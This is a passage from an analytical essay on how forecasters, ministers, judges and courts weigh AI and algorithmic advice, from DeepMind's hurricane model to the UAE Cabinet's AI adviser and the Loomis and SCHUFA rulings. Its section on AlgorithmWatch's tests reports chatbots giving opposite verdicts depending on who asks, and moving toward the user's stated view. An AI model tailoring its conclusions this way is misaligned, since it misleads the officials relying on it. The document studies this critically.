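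These numbers come from few storms. The three-day Atlantic comparison covers 103 forecasts, but they come from at most 11 storms, and successive forecasts of the same storm tend to err in the same direction. The five-day comparison covers only 59 forecasts.

DeepMind's lead has continued in 2026. Through 6 September, its five-day track errors were up to 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts, according to WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Its wind forecasts were about as good as the official ones, and HCCA's were the best. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, compiled the scores, which combine the Atlantic and the Pacific. The Pacific had a record number of hurricanes in 2026 and the Atlantic had none until October, so the 30% probably reflects mostly Pacific storms, where DeepMind already had its biggest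 lead.

Franklin, Cangialosi and Martinez also co-wrote the *Nature* paper, so some of the people who score the model helped with the research behind it. This matters less than it would elsewhere, because other people can check the scores. The National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* (2026) page provides the errors of individual official Atlantic forecasts back to 1970.

Not all AI models have good records, and a forecaster who trusted them in general would have been badly wrong about wind speed. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* that AI models persistently underestimate storm strength. According to WPLG Local 10, the European forecasting centre's AI model was about as good as DeepMind's at forecasting tracks in 2025, but its wind speed forecasts were worse than assuming typical behaviour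 for the time and place. The model's developers introduced a correction in August 2026 that cut the wind error by a factor of three in tests on 2025 storms.

### Whether forecasters give DeepMind enough weight

In 2025 forecasters could usually see DeepMind's prediction, but their track forecasts were still worse than DeepMind's. This often happens when an AI is better than the people using it. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that the official forecast surpasses any individual model. His claim was fair for conventional models, since official Atlantic track forecasts were about 5% more skilful than the best of them between 2023 and 2025. It doesn't hold for tracks in 2025 once DeepMind is included.

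The Center might still do better to blend DeepMind's track with other forecasts than to publish it alone. The formula for the best weight would still have given HCCA's three-day Atlantic forecasts some weight in 2025 unless the correlation between their errors and DeepMind's was above roughly 0.76 (66.5/87.4). Hogsett says that AI and physics-based models make different types of error, which suggests that a blend could beat both. The Center has the records to calculate the correlation.

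A formula based on past performance also has trouble with new models. In 2025, HCCA had no earlier seasons of live DeepMind forecasts to use, but a forecaster could start relying on DeepMind's model after seeing it do well for a few weeks.

### Hurricane Isaias

The models disagreed about Isaias, which formed in the southern Gulf of Mexico on 6 October 2026. The physics-based models predicted a weaker, slower storm that would come ashore in or near Louisiana or Mississippi, while the AI models predicted a stronger, faster one that would hit Alabama or the Florida Panhandle (Lowry, 2026, *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*).

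The Center's first forecast fell in between, with landfall somewhere from New Orleans to Panama City Beach (Klos, *Tropical Depression 9 Forms in the Gulf*, 2026). The next morning it moved its track east, though not as far as DeepMind's or HCCA's. Predictions of a stronger, faster storm on the eastern side also led it to issue coastal watches (EconoTimes, *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East*, 2026).

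At 4 a.m. on 8 October the models' forecasts still differed. Philippe Papin, the forecaster on duty, had also helped to write the 2025 verification report. In the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026), he favoured DeepMind and HCCA because they "have been our best performing track guidance this year".

Papin's forecast positions imply a landfall near the border of Alabama and Florida. Isaias came ashore about 40 hours after the forecast near Destin, Florida, roughly 65 miles farther east and within a couple of hours of the implied time. Its winds at landfall were 105 mph, the same speed the forecast gave for the afternoon before landfall.

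Lowry reports an analysis by HurriLab, a weather company Hogsett founded after leading the Center's adoption of AI models. It found that the physics-based systems had track errors more than double the five-year average and predicted landfall at least a day late. DeepMind's model came closest on the landfall location and, three days ahead, predicted the time to within a few hours. However, the Center's director, Michael Brennan, says in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) that the Center forecast the storm's strength better than DeepMind did.

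So if Papin had given all the models equal weight, the track forecast would have been worse. Following DeepMind alone would have improved the track forecast but worsened the wind speed forecast. The hurricane warning covered Destin despite the 65-mile miss, because it ran from Ocean Springs, Mississippi, to beyond Panama City. But the miss could have misled people about where the worst flooding would be, since on that coast the wind drives water ashore mainly to the east of the storm's centre.

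Papin's two favoured aids may not have been separate opinions. If HCCA is one of the aids to which the Center added DeepMind's model in 2026, the two agree partly because HCCA includes that model, and a forecaster who counted them as two opinions would give DeepMind's model more weight than intended. The extra weight would have helped with the track of Isaias, but it might not help with a different storm.

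### What forecasters add

Forecasters keep the official forecast steady because a model can shift a storm's predicted path a long way in one update and back in the next, and officials can't start and cancel an evacuation every six hours. Suppose a forecaster always moves the official track halfway toward a model's latest position. If the model jumps 60 miles east and stays there, the official track moves 30 miles, then reaches 45, then 52.5. If the model jumps back in the next update, the official track never gets more than 30 miles from where it started. The forecaster loses some accuracy when a jump is real in order to avoid false alarms.

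This happened with Hurricane Lowell, which brushed the western islands of Hawaii in September 2026. WPLG Local 10 reports that DeepMind had much smaller track errors than the official forecast, but its forecasts jumped around before settling on an eastward trend. The official track moved east gradually, and Franklin thought it had found the right path sooner.

DeepMind's track forecasts may therefore be more accurate partly because the Center deliberately gives up some accuracy to keep its own forecasts steady. The size of this effect would be easy to check by having a computer smooth DeepMind's forecasts with the halfway rule. If the smoothed forecasts were both steadier and more accurate than the official track, forecasters would be giving up too much accuracy for steadiness. Forecasters might still be better than the rule at telling a real change from a passing one.

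Forecasters also collect and interpret new evidence, whereas most government advisers can only work with the evidence they are given. Isaias became a hurricane in the official record after an instrument dropped from an aircraft measured its wind. In 2025, when the storms Humberto and Imelda were close enough to affect each other and the models' forecasts of Imelda's path diverged, the Center had a plane circle both storms on the same flight. Reinhart says in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* that this was the first use of that strategy and that it got more data into the models.

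Extreme storms are a harder test of the forecasters' value. Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica in October 2025, was one of the strongest Atlantic hurricanes on record. DeepMind's model predicted its track better than any other model did, even though few of the past storms it was trained on were as strong. The official track forecast was about as accurate. The official wind speed forecast was more accurate than any model's up to four days ahead. Five days before landfall, when Melissa was a 40-knot tropical storm, the Center predicted that it would reach 125 knots.

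DeepMind says its model helped the Center make that forecast. This may well be true, since the forecasters saw the model's predictions. If so, Melissa is an example of people improving on an AI's advice and not just diluting it. Cangialosi and colleagues also find that official forecasts caught more cases of rapid strengthening (winds rising by at least 30 knots in a day) than the models did. But that comparison covers 2023 to 2025, and DeepMind's model was in live use only in 2025.

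AI may be taking over part of the work of describing uncertainty. DeepMind's model now produces 1,000 scenarios for each storm, up from 50. If the scenarios reflect the real odds, a disastrous path with a 1 in 200 chance would appear in only 22% of 50-scenario sets but in almost all 1,000-scenario sets. Someone still has to decide what to tell people about such a path. WGCU's *Hurricane model developed by Google boosted with artificial intelligence showing promise* (2026) notes that an extra day could influence evacuation decisions on the Gulf Coast, particularly when a storm strengthens quickly.

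A mayor cannot tell from a storm's track and wind speed which streets will flood. In a discussion of Isaias, Papin warned of life-threatening storm surge along a named stretch of coast, long power cuts and flash floods, and told residents to follow any evacuation instructions from local officials. DeepMind's model can forecast rainfall as well as track and wind, so forecasters are not the only source of information on hazards, but they turn that information into instructions and sign them.

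Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that meteorologists are "a little uncomfortable" relying on a model without knowing why it is right. An explanation would help a forecaster spot the storm on which the model is about to fail. But hundreds of scored forecasts are better evidence than an explanation for deciding how much weight the model deserves on average.

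### Why a hurricane forecast is easy to score

The Center can check a five-day forecast against what happened five days later. It predicts the same two quantities every time, and it issued 538 forecasts for the Atlantic and eastern Pacific in 2025. These quick, frequent checks allowed DeepMind's model to go from an experiment to one of the Center's two favoured track aids in little more than a year.

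Unlike a judge's decision to jail someone, a hurricane forecast doesn't affect the outcome it predicts, so the Center can score every model on the same set of forecasts, including models whose advice it rejected. It scores them against the "best track", its own reconstruction of each storm's path and strength, made afterwards from all the available data.

These advantages apply to forecasting a storm but not to warning people about it. A warning changes who is in the storm's path when it arrives, and nobody can observe how many people would have stayed if the Center had worded the warning differently or issued it six hours earlier. The Center can measure how accurate and steady its forecasts are, but it has no comparable score for its advice on surge, flooding and evacuation, where its staff believe human judgement matters most.

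## AI advisers to ministers and cabinets

Ministers mostly need advice on questions such as what to do about a tax or a hospital. This advice can't be scored the way the Hurricane Center scores forecasts, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the minister had decided otherwise. Since 2025, some ministers have been getting such advice from language models. They can ask a chatbot for reasons, object to them and get a reply, much as with a human adviser, whereas a caseworker who doubts a forecast of 200 days can't ask the software why it is so long.

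It is more natural to treat a language model's answer as one more opinion than a risk score, but harder to tell what that opinion is worth. A risk score is the same for everyone who enters the same data, whereas a language model's answer can change with the wording of the question. The reasons it gives can also be persuasive when they are wrong. Jones and colleagues found that models arguing for wrong answers persuaded people about half the time if nobody revealed the right answers. Ministers seldom find out the right answers either.

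### The Cabinet adviser in the United Arab Emirates

In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of the Cabinet in January 2026. It would also join the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. According to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*, the aim was to analyse these bodies' decisions immediately, give technical advice and make policies more efficient. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System*, an undated web page, describes the system in the present tense as a member of these boards, but this doesn't show what it has contributed to any meeting.

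On 2 September 2026 the UAE Cabinet approved the Cabinet AI Advisor, a system of 32 specialised AI advisers. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, the system uses an approved set of sources to analyse the policies, programmes and legislation that come before the Cabinet. It assesses each subject's financial, economic, social and environmental effects, compares it with practice elsewhere and with national priorities, and produces recommendations. It also tracks what happens to decisions after ministers make them. The technology site tbreak, citing press reports, adds that the system links new subjects to past Cabinet decisions and gives a final recommendation on each.

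The government didn't name the system's models in its September statement, though software that analyses laws and writes recommendations presumably relies on language models. It also didn't say whether the system is the advisory member promised for January or something new.

Formally, ministers decide. Emirati AI specialists quoted in Al Bayan's *خبراء إماراتيون* (2026) expect the adviser to support ministers without replacing them, and one wants clear rules on transparency, verification and accountability. But at the same September meeting, the Cabinet approved a system for issuing its decisions with AI support, to keep work going and make decisions quickly. The AI might only draft the text of what ministers have already agreed, or it might write decisions that ministers then approve. In the second case, their power to reject a decision could matter as little as the Polish clerks' power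 to override a profile.

The official statements contain no figures on how often ministers accept, change or reject the recommendations. The Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, which is also meant to use the adviser, met in November 2026 and reviewed the government's AI projects. Emarat Al Youm's *«الوزاري للذكاء الاصطناعي والتنمية» يستعرض مستجدات تنفيذ المبادرات الحكومية* (2026) covers an agenda that ran from the labour market to taxes but doesn't mention the adviser. The Cabinet had approved the system only two months earlier, so little can be concluded from the omission.

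An acceptance rate would also be hard to interpret. If ministers took the AI's advice 95% of the time, the advice might be excellent, ministers might be approving it without reading it, or the system might be recommending what they already wanted. To tell these apart, the Cabinet Office would have to record what the responsible ministry proposed before seeing the AI's recommendation, the recommendation itself, and the final decision.

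Ministers may also follow the advice for reasons unrelated to its quality. In April 2026 the government announced that within two years it would move half of its sectors and services to agentic AI, which carries out a series of steps on its own. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes Sheikh Mohammed as saying that the government will assess ministers on their ability to adopt the change and their speed in doing so. A minister assessed this way might not want to be known for rejecting what AI recommends, even though adopting AI doesn't require agreeing with it.

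### Ministers who use chatbots informally

Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, consulted AI tools without a formal arrangement. He told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* in August 2025 that he often used them, "if for nothing else than for a second opinion". Danh (2025) reports in *AI in government?* that his questions included what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite.

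The Ukrainian news agency UNN titled its report on the criticism of Kristersson's use of AI tools *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*. His spokesperson replied that he did not put sensitive information into the tools, which addresses the worry about leaks but not the one about influence. The complaint about voting is weaker than it sounds, because Swedes didn't vote for Kristersson's human advisers either. However, colleagues can ask a human adviser what they told the prime minister, while a private chat may leave no record that others can examine.

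Kristersson's two questions carry different risks. Staff can check an answer about what other countries have done. Asking for the opposite view is a sensible use of software that can generate arguments for almost anything, as long as the user remembers that it would have generated arguments for the original view just as readily.

It is hard to find out how officials use chatbots. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* describes the case of Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, who told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often used chatbots, particularly Claude, for an hour or two a day to structure his thoughts. He would ask for a structure and two or three more ideas, think about the answer and try again, usually four or five times. AlgorithmWatch filed a freedom of information request for the prompts he had written as minister, and the ministry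 answered that he had not used chatbots in that role. AlgorithmWatch finds it hard to see how a minister's thinking could fall outside the job, and I agree.

In Britain, *New Scientist* obtained just seven of the technology secretary Peter Kyle's ChatGPT prompts, including one asking which podcasts he should appear on and another asking why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected later requests for broader lists as "vexatious". Researchers could count how often officials overrode software in Poland and Dane County because they had both the recommendations and the decisions, but for most ministers' chats they have neither the prompts nor the answers.

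### How the question steers the answer

An adviser's opinion is independent only if it would be the same whoever asked. AlgorithmWatch tested this with prompts of the kind officials might write. One prompt asked a language model to reply to two emails about a parliamentary hearing on AI regulation. The first, from the office of the centre-left politician Saskia Esken, supported strong rules and raised concerns about dominant companies. The second, from the office of the centre-right politician Friedrich Merz, raised concerns about the cost of complying with sweeping rules. Both asked which position the evidence most strongly supported. The model favoured strong regulation in its reply to Esken's office and caution in its reply to Merz's, with "medium" confidence in both.

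AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician. But the emails also expressed different worries, and the prompt told the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient, so the names may not have mattered. Either way, an office that received only one of the replies would have seen no sign that the same evidence could be used to support the other side.

Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy. A likely cause is that developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like to be agreed with. It makes a minister's own opinion count twice. Suppose a minister expects a scheme to cost 100 million, and a model that knew nothing of this would estimate 200 million. The minister mentions the first figure, and the model moves 40% of the way towards it and answers 160 million. The minister splits the difference and settles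 on 130 million, believing that the model's view has had a weight of 0.5. Measured against what the model would have answered by itself, the weight is only

weight intended × (1 − share of the gap the model gave up) = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

A researcher who saw only the chat would calculate 0.5 too, and might conclude that the minister had listened well.

In another test, AlgorithmWatch asked the model to rate the strength of an argument for nuclear power from 0 to 1, and changed only the organisation it was attributed to. The rating was 0.78 when the source was an economic research institute at the university ETH Zurich, and 0.58 when it was the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model's explanation was that the foundation was unlikely to have made the argument. That is a fair reason to suspect a misquotation, but the question was about the argument's strength. AlgorithmWatch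 points out that many people would take an argument more seriously if it had persuaded an opponent.

These tests, which use a method from a 2026 paper by Michele Loi, were small and don't cover the newest models. They also don't show how often answers change. In some cases, similar changes made no difference, or the answer included a note that the model was being asked to support a particular view.

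Some guidance tells officials to add context to their prompts, such as which minister a briefing is for, but such details might bias the answer. German federal guidelines and a guide from Cambridge's Bennett School also recommend trying several prompts. It would help if someone with no stake in the matter wrote a neutral prompt before the minister's view was known. The minister has better reason to rely on the answer if it stays the same when the prompt names a different politician.

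### When ministries consult the same models

Even perfectly neutral questions would not give ten ministries ten separate opinions if they all put them to the same model. Suppose each ministry gets an estimate that is typically out by 10%, and the cabinet averages all ten. If s is the typical error of one estimate, n the number of estimates and r the correlation between any two estimates' errors, the typical error of the average is

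s × √((1 + (n − 1)·r) / n)

The average is as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)·r) unrelated estimates. The table shows the results for ten ministries.

| Error correlation | Typical error of the average | Equivalent number of unrelated estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 7.4% | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 9.1% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 1 |

The correlations here are only illustrative, but there are reasons to expect high ones. Governments buy from a few suppliers. In the summer of 2025, more than 6,000 British officials were using Redbox, an in-house chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models and Claude. By October the government was winding it down, partly because many departments could use Microsoft's Copilot for free. The Cabinet Office was moving to Google's Gemini, and the justice ministry had arranged ChatGPT for 2,500 staff. Different companies' models also learn from much of the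 same text. AlgorithmWatch warns that if officials learn to write prompts from the same templates, their apparent consensus may just be the chatbots' answers converging.

The formula behind the American tariffs of April 2025 may have come from a chatbot. Observers worked out the formula and found that several chatbots gave the same one when asked how to solve trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch acknowledges that nobody can prove officials got it from a chatbot, and it might be simple enough for a person to have thought of it. Still, the episode shows that asking a second chatbot may not produce a different opinion. The chatbots also warned that the formula was extremely simplistic, so anyone who used one for this purpose must have disregarded the warning.

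The Emirati Cabinet's 32 AI advisers raise the same problem if they run on one model. They are specialists, so they probably answer different questions most of the time, and having 32 may well cover more subjects. But if they agreed, that would be only weak evidence that they were right. If an approved source overstates population growth, for example, the financial, social and environmental assessments could all repeat the mistake and seem to support one another.

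Human experts share errors too. A cabinet that hears from ten like-minded economists might gain more from one language model than from an eleventh economist. That benefit may shrink if the economists have all consulted the model before the meeting, because their advice could then repeat its errors.

### Two AIs and a city manager

The City Manager Game, the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, tested what people do when two AIs advise them. As part of a university course, 69 participants played city managers and made 32 forecasts each, such as how many businesses would apply for a grant. For each forecast, they made a first estimate, saw advice and then made a final estimate. The advice was labelled as coming from the city's own AI, a personal AI or a human expert, but the researchers had set all the numbers beforehand, and no live AI or expert took part.

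When the city's AI was the only adviser, participants gave it a weight of 0.65. When both AIs gave advice, participants gave the city's AI 0.37, the personal AI 0.28 and their own first estimate 0.35, so the two AIs together got the same 0.65. Participants seem to have made room for the personal AI by giving less weight to the city's AI, not to their own judgement. That is sensible if the personal AI is a near-copy of the city's, but too cautious if it is a good independent source. The tasks differed between rounds and everyone did them in the same order, so the match could be a coincidence.

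Small obstacles strongly affected whether people sought advice. In some rounds, participants had to type a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's forecast. They obtained it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code but only 25% with a ten-character one. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained it in these rounds, and three always did. If ministers behave similarly, a chatbot on their phone has an advantage over an expert they can see only by appointment, even if the expert knows more.

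The researchers also worked out how an official adviser should respond to a client who may be privately consulting a personal AI. Suppose a civil servant believes a scheme will cost 100 million and expects the minister's chatbot to say 140 million. The minister has no view and weighs all advice equally. If the civil servant were sure the minister would ask the chatbot, they could say 60 million, and the minister would average the two figures to get 100 million. But a minister who didn't ask the chatbot would be left with 60 million. If the chances are even, the civil servant does best in the researchers' model by saying 92 million, which leaves the minister with 92 million without the chatbot or 116 million with it.

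Dishonestly saying 92 reduces the minister's typical error only slightly, from 14.1 million with the civil servant's honest figure to 12.6 million. The problem disappears if the civil servant knows whether the minister will use the chatbot, because the two can then discuss its estimate openly. Secrecy about chatbot use could therefore make human advice worse as well.

The researchers tested a cruder version, in which the city's AI was wrong by the same amount as the personal AI but in the opposite direction. Participants' final forecasts were off by an average of 24.9, compared with 30.3 when the advice was unadjusted, but the difference could be due to chance. They also used the true answers to set the adjustment, which no real adviser could do.

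### What an AI adviser can do well

The Emirati government's main argument for its adviser is speed. This is plausible, since a model can read a draft law in minutes, but the published evidence is poor. The trade newsletter Middle East AI News reports that an earlier Emirati project made lawmaking up to 70% faster, but the same article also describes the 70% as what the project was designed to achieve. Until someone publishes how long laws took before and after the project, it is better to treat the figure as a target.

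Breadth may be a greater advantage. One of the specialists in Al Bayan gives the example of a transport policy, which can affect the economy, the environment and infrastructure. A transport expert may not know what the housing ministry decided last year, but software that compares each proposal with past Cabinet decisions could flag any conflict. People can check such a warning, so it can be useful even if the model's recommendations deserve little weight. The risk scores in Colorado seem to have helped similarly, by improving the discussion without determining the decision.

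Language models may also be useful for forecasting. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests in which bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions. If a government found that bots and professionals were equally accurate on the subjects it cares about, the best weighted average of their forecasts would give each half the weight, however strongly their errors were correlated.

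But a bot's good result in such a contest wouldn't show that a minister's chatbot forecasts as well as a professional, because the contest's questions are fixed and no minister hints at the preferred answer. A forecast of the deficit also doesn't settle how large a deficit is acceptable, just as Kentucky's risk scores didn't settle how many people to release.

Some of an AI adviser's predictions can still be checked against outcomes. The Emirati system already assesses the financial effects of proposals and tracks what happens to them. If the Cabinet kept the system's forecasts of costs and take-up alongside the finance ministry's, it would know within a few years which to trust more on each subject. DeepMind's hurricane model gained influence through this kind of comparison.

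### An AI seat on the National Security Council

Advice to a cabinet also changes what ministers say to one another. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) explored this for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*. They asked technology and regional experts to imagine a Chinese blockade of Taiwan in which the US National Security Council had an AI adviser that could suggest military options and explain their likely consequences.

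In a 2024 discussion of an imaginary AI adviser, the experts did not defer to it. They immediately wanted to know how it worked and why it recommended what it did, and to compare its advice with that of the human experts in the room. The AI became "just another voice in the process" and had to earn the group's confidence. Chivvis and Kavanagh conclude that it could slow decisions down, because somebody has to assess the extra advice. A discussion of an imaginary system is weak evidence about how officials would treat a real one that had been right for months.

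Some experts think an AI adviser could reduce groupthink or make it worse. It could suggest options nobody had considered or argue against the one everybody preferred. But if members of the group thought it knew everything, they might hesitate to contradict it, which one expert compared to having Henry Kissinger at the table.

The timing of the AI's advice may determine which of these happens. If members read its recommendation before the meeting, their opinions will already have moved towards it, and the president will learn little from their agreement. They could instead write down their own views first, much as in the procedure Berger and colleagues tested. The AI could then criticise the leading option. Staff would have to present that option without revealing that the president favours it, because the AI might otherwise find fewer faults.

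Chivvis and Kavanagh also expect an AI adviser to favour the assumptions of the agency that builds it. The richest agencies can build the best systems, so the Defense Department might gain influence over the State Department. This may matter less where governments buy the same commercial models, as in Britain. Agencies can still shape the advice by writing the model's instructions and choosing its sources. In the Emirates, whoever approves the adviser's sources may therefore hold much of its influence.

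## Legal rules on how much an AI recommendation may weigh

A cabinet can give an AI adviser as much weight as it likes. Officials have less freedom when they decide about individuals, because courts and legislatures have begun to limit how far software may determine a prison sentence, a loan or a benefit. Wisconsin's highest court lets judges use a risk score as long as it isn't the deciding factor. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score can itself be the decision if lenders nearly always turn down people with low scores.

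### A risk score as one factor in a sentence

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge ordered a background report that included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that compares a person's criminal record and interview answers with data on other offenders. Loomis scored as high risk on all three of its scales, which cover misconduct before trial, new crimes in general and new violent crimes.

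The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone, but the prosecutor cited them anyway. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. Loomis was sentenced to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

Loomis appealed, arguing that using the score violated due process, the constitutional right to fair legal procedure. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) addresses three objections. The first was that Loomis couldn't check the score's accuracy because Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treats its formula as a trade secret. The court answered that he could check the 21 questions and answers about his record and argue that the resulting score was wrong. This only partly answers the objection, because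 Loomis still couldn't see how the formula weighed those answers. If it gave too much weight to an arrest at 16, for example, he could confirm that the arrest happened but couldn't challenge the weight.

Loomis also objected that the score describes a group of similar offenders and not an individual. The court agreed and said the score therefore must not be the deciding factor. But it thought a judge could tailor a sentence better with more information, and it expected judges to disregard the score where it didn't fit the offender. Wisconsin's corrections department predicts that its staff will disagree with such tools in about 10% of cases. Loomis also objected that COMPAS takes gender into account. The court allowed the use of gender because men and women reoffend at different rates, so a tool that ignored gender would misjudge both.

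The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, or as the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report that contains the scores must carry written warnings that the formula is secret, that the scores rely on group data, that the tool lacks a validation study in Wisconsin, that studies suggest COMPAS may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk, and that the tool was not designed for sentencing.

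The limits are hard to reconcile. A judge may use a low score to help divert someone from prison but may not use the scores to determine who goes there, even though these are the same decision for an offender on the borderline.

The warnings call for caution but don't specify how much judges should discount the score. The opinion mentions studies that put COMPAS's predictive accuracy between 0.50 and 0.73, presumably on the usual scale, where 0.5 is no better than chance. A judge who believed the lowest figure should ignore the score, while the highest would make COMPAS about as accurate as Allegheny County's tool.

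### Why nobody can check the weight

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin concluded that the sentencing judge had given COMPAS "little or no weight". It relied heavily on the judge's statement, made after Loomis had challenged the sentence, that the sentence would have been exactly the same without the score. That may well be true, since the judge had plenty of other reasons. But at sentencing the judge had listed the risk assessment among the reasons for ruling out probation, and there is no way to test whether the sentence would have been the same without it.

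Suppose a judge reads the file and the score together and estimates a 70% risk of reoffending, while the score implies 80%. The score had a weight of 0.5 if the judge would have said 60% from the file alone, and 0 if the judge would have said 70% anyway. The court record is the same in both cases. Wisconsin could have required judges to write down a provisional sentence before opening the score, as Fribourg's caseworkers recorded an estimate before seeing the forecast.

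Nobody measures how much a judge defers to a risk score or to a probation officer. But under *Loomis*, the lawfulness of a sentence depends on how much the judge deferred to the risk score.

The weight a judge gives a risk score is also different from whether the score changes the outcome. Suppose a judge refuses probation to anyone whose risk of reoffending is above 50%. For one defendant, the judge's own estimate is 48% and the score implies 80%. Giving the score a weight of only 0.1 raises the estimate to 51.2%, so the defendant goes to prison because of the score. For another, the judge's own estimate is 70% and the score implies 90%. A weight of 0.8 raises the estimate to 86%, but this defendant would have gone to prison without the score.

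A strict ban on determinative use would therefore stop the score from ever changing an outcome, and judges would have little reason to look at it. The court probably meant that the score must not be the only real reason for a decision. But then the requirement to give independent reasons constrains judges little, because COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, and most people with a high score will have a record that the judge can cite separately.

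Two justices who agreed with the result tried to make the test clearer. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, and quoted a 1974 dictionary on the difference. This doesn't help much, since both words describe the judge's private reasoning. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to explain the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. An appeal court could then see whether the judge had understood the score, though it still couldn't measure how much weight the judge gave it. Abrahamson doubted that the justices themselves understood the tool. They had asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. She wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get", yet it had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe.

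### A score as the decision in European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, from the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, notes that the word "solely" had long been a concern because an organisation might escape the rule by having an employee click "approve".

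The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, narrowed that loophole. A lender had refused a German applicant a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and roughly how it was calculated, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

The Court held that the word "decision" is broad enough to cover the calculation of a score. SCHUFA produced the score automatically, so the remaining question was whether the score significantly affected the applicant. To answer it, the Court relied on the German court's description that lenders drew "strongly" on the score and that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score's legal status therefore depends on a factual finding about how others use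 it.

The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision under Article 22 are entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the lender would have to provide information that only SCHUFA has, and SCHUFA would have no duty to provide it.

Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency, as well as the lender, must now comply with Article 22. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person never objects. The ruling didn't settle whether SCHUFA had broken the law. The law firm Michalsons notes that the case went back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring.

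The European test is easier to apply than the Wisconsin one because a regulator can count how many people with low scores a lender refused, without asking the lender for its reasons. But a high count doesn't prove that the score caused the refusals, since a loan officer might have refused the same people on the same facts without seeing the score. For example, the judges in Dane County agreed with the recommendation in about 70% of the cases where they hadn't seen it.

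The test could also encourage token disagreement. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores could tell its staff to approve another 15 at random. The score would then no longer lead to refusal in almost all cases, even though nobody had considered the applicants any more carefully.

### From lenders to public bodies

The SCHUFA ruling concerned a private company, but the GDPR also covers most public bodies, and the Court's definition of a decision isn't limited to lending. Two weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the ruling to the public employment service. The service had planned to use an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups by their chances of finding work, and advisers could change the result. A lower court had allowed this because the advisers made the final decision. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned the lower court's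 ruling because the case depended on how far the algorithm's result governed the advisers' decisions in practice.

Poland's profiling would probably fail this test because clerks overrode fewer than 1 in 100 profiles. Fribourg's forecasts would probably pass it if Switzerland were in the EU, because caseworkers' estimates hardly changed. The same kind of software can therefore be lawful in one job centre and unlawful in another, depending on how busy the staff are and what their supervisors expect. That makes sense if the aim is to protect people from decisions nobody has thought about, but it makes choosing a system difficult, because an agency has to choose before it knows how staff will use it.

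An agency whose staff follow the score closely may be able to continue if the legislature authorises automated decisions with safeguards. Asking for that authorisation at least makes the choice public. A separate EU directive sets a similar rule for police and criminal courts.

Loomis had complained about secrecy, and he would have learned considerably more under a later ruling by the Court of Justice. In February 2025 the Court considered an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had led a mobile phone company to refuse a customer a contract costing about €10 a month. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. A copy of the formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret must show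 the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

### Rules that keep a person in charge

The EU's AI Act is meant to make human review effective. It classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including deciding who is eligible for public benefits and assessing the risk that someone will reoffend. Some systems are exempt from this classification if they don't materially influence decisions, but this exception never covers systems that profile people. Because a reoffending score profiles people, it would be high-risk however little weight officials gave it.

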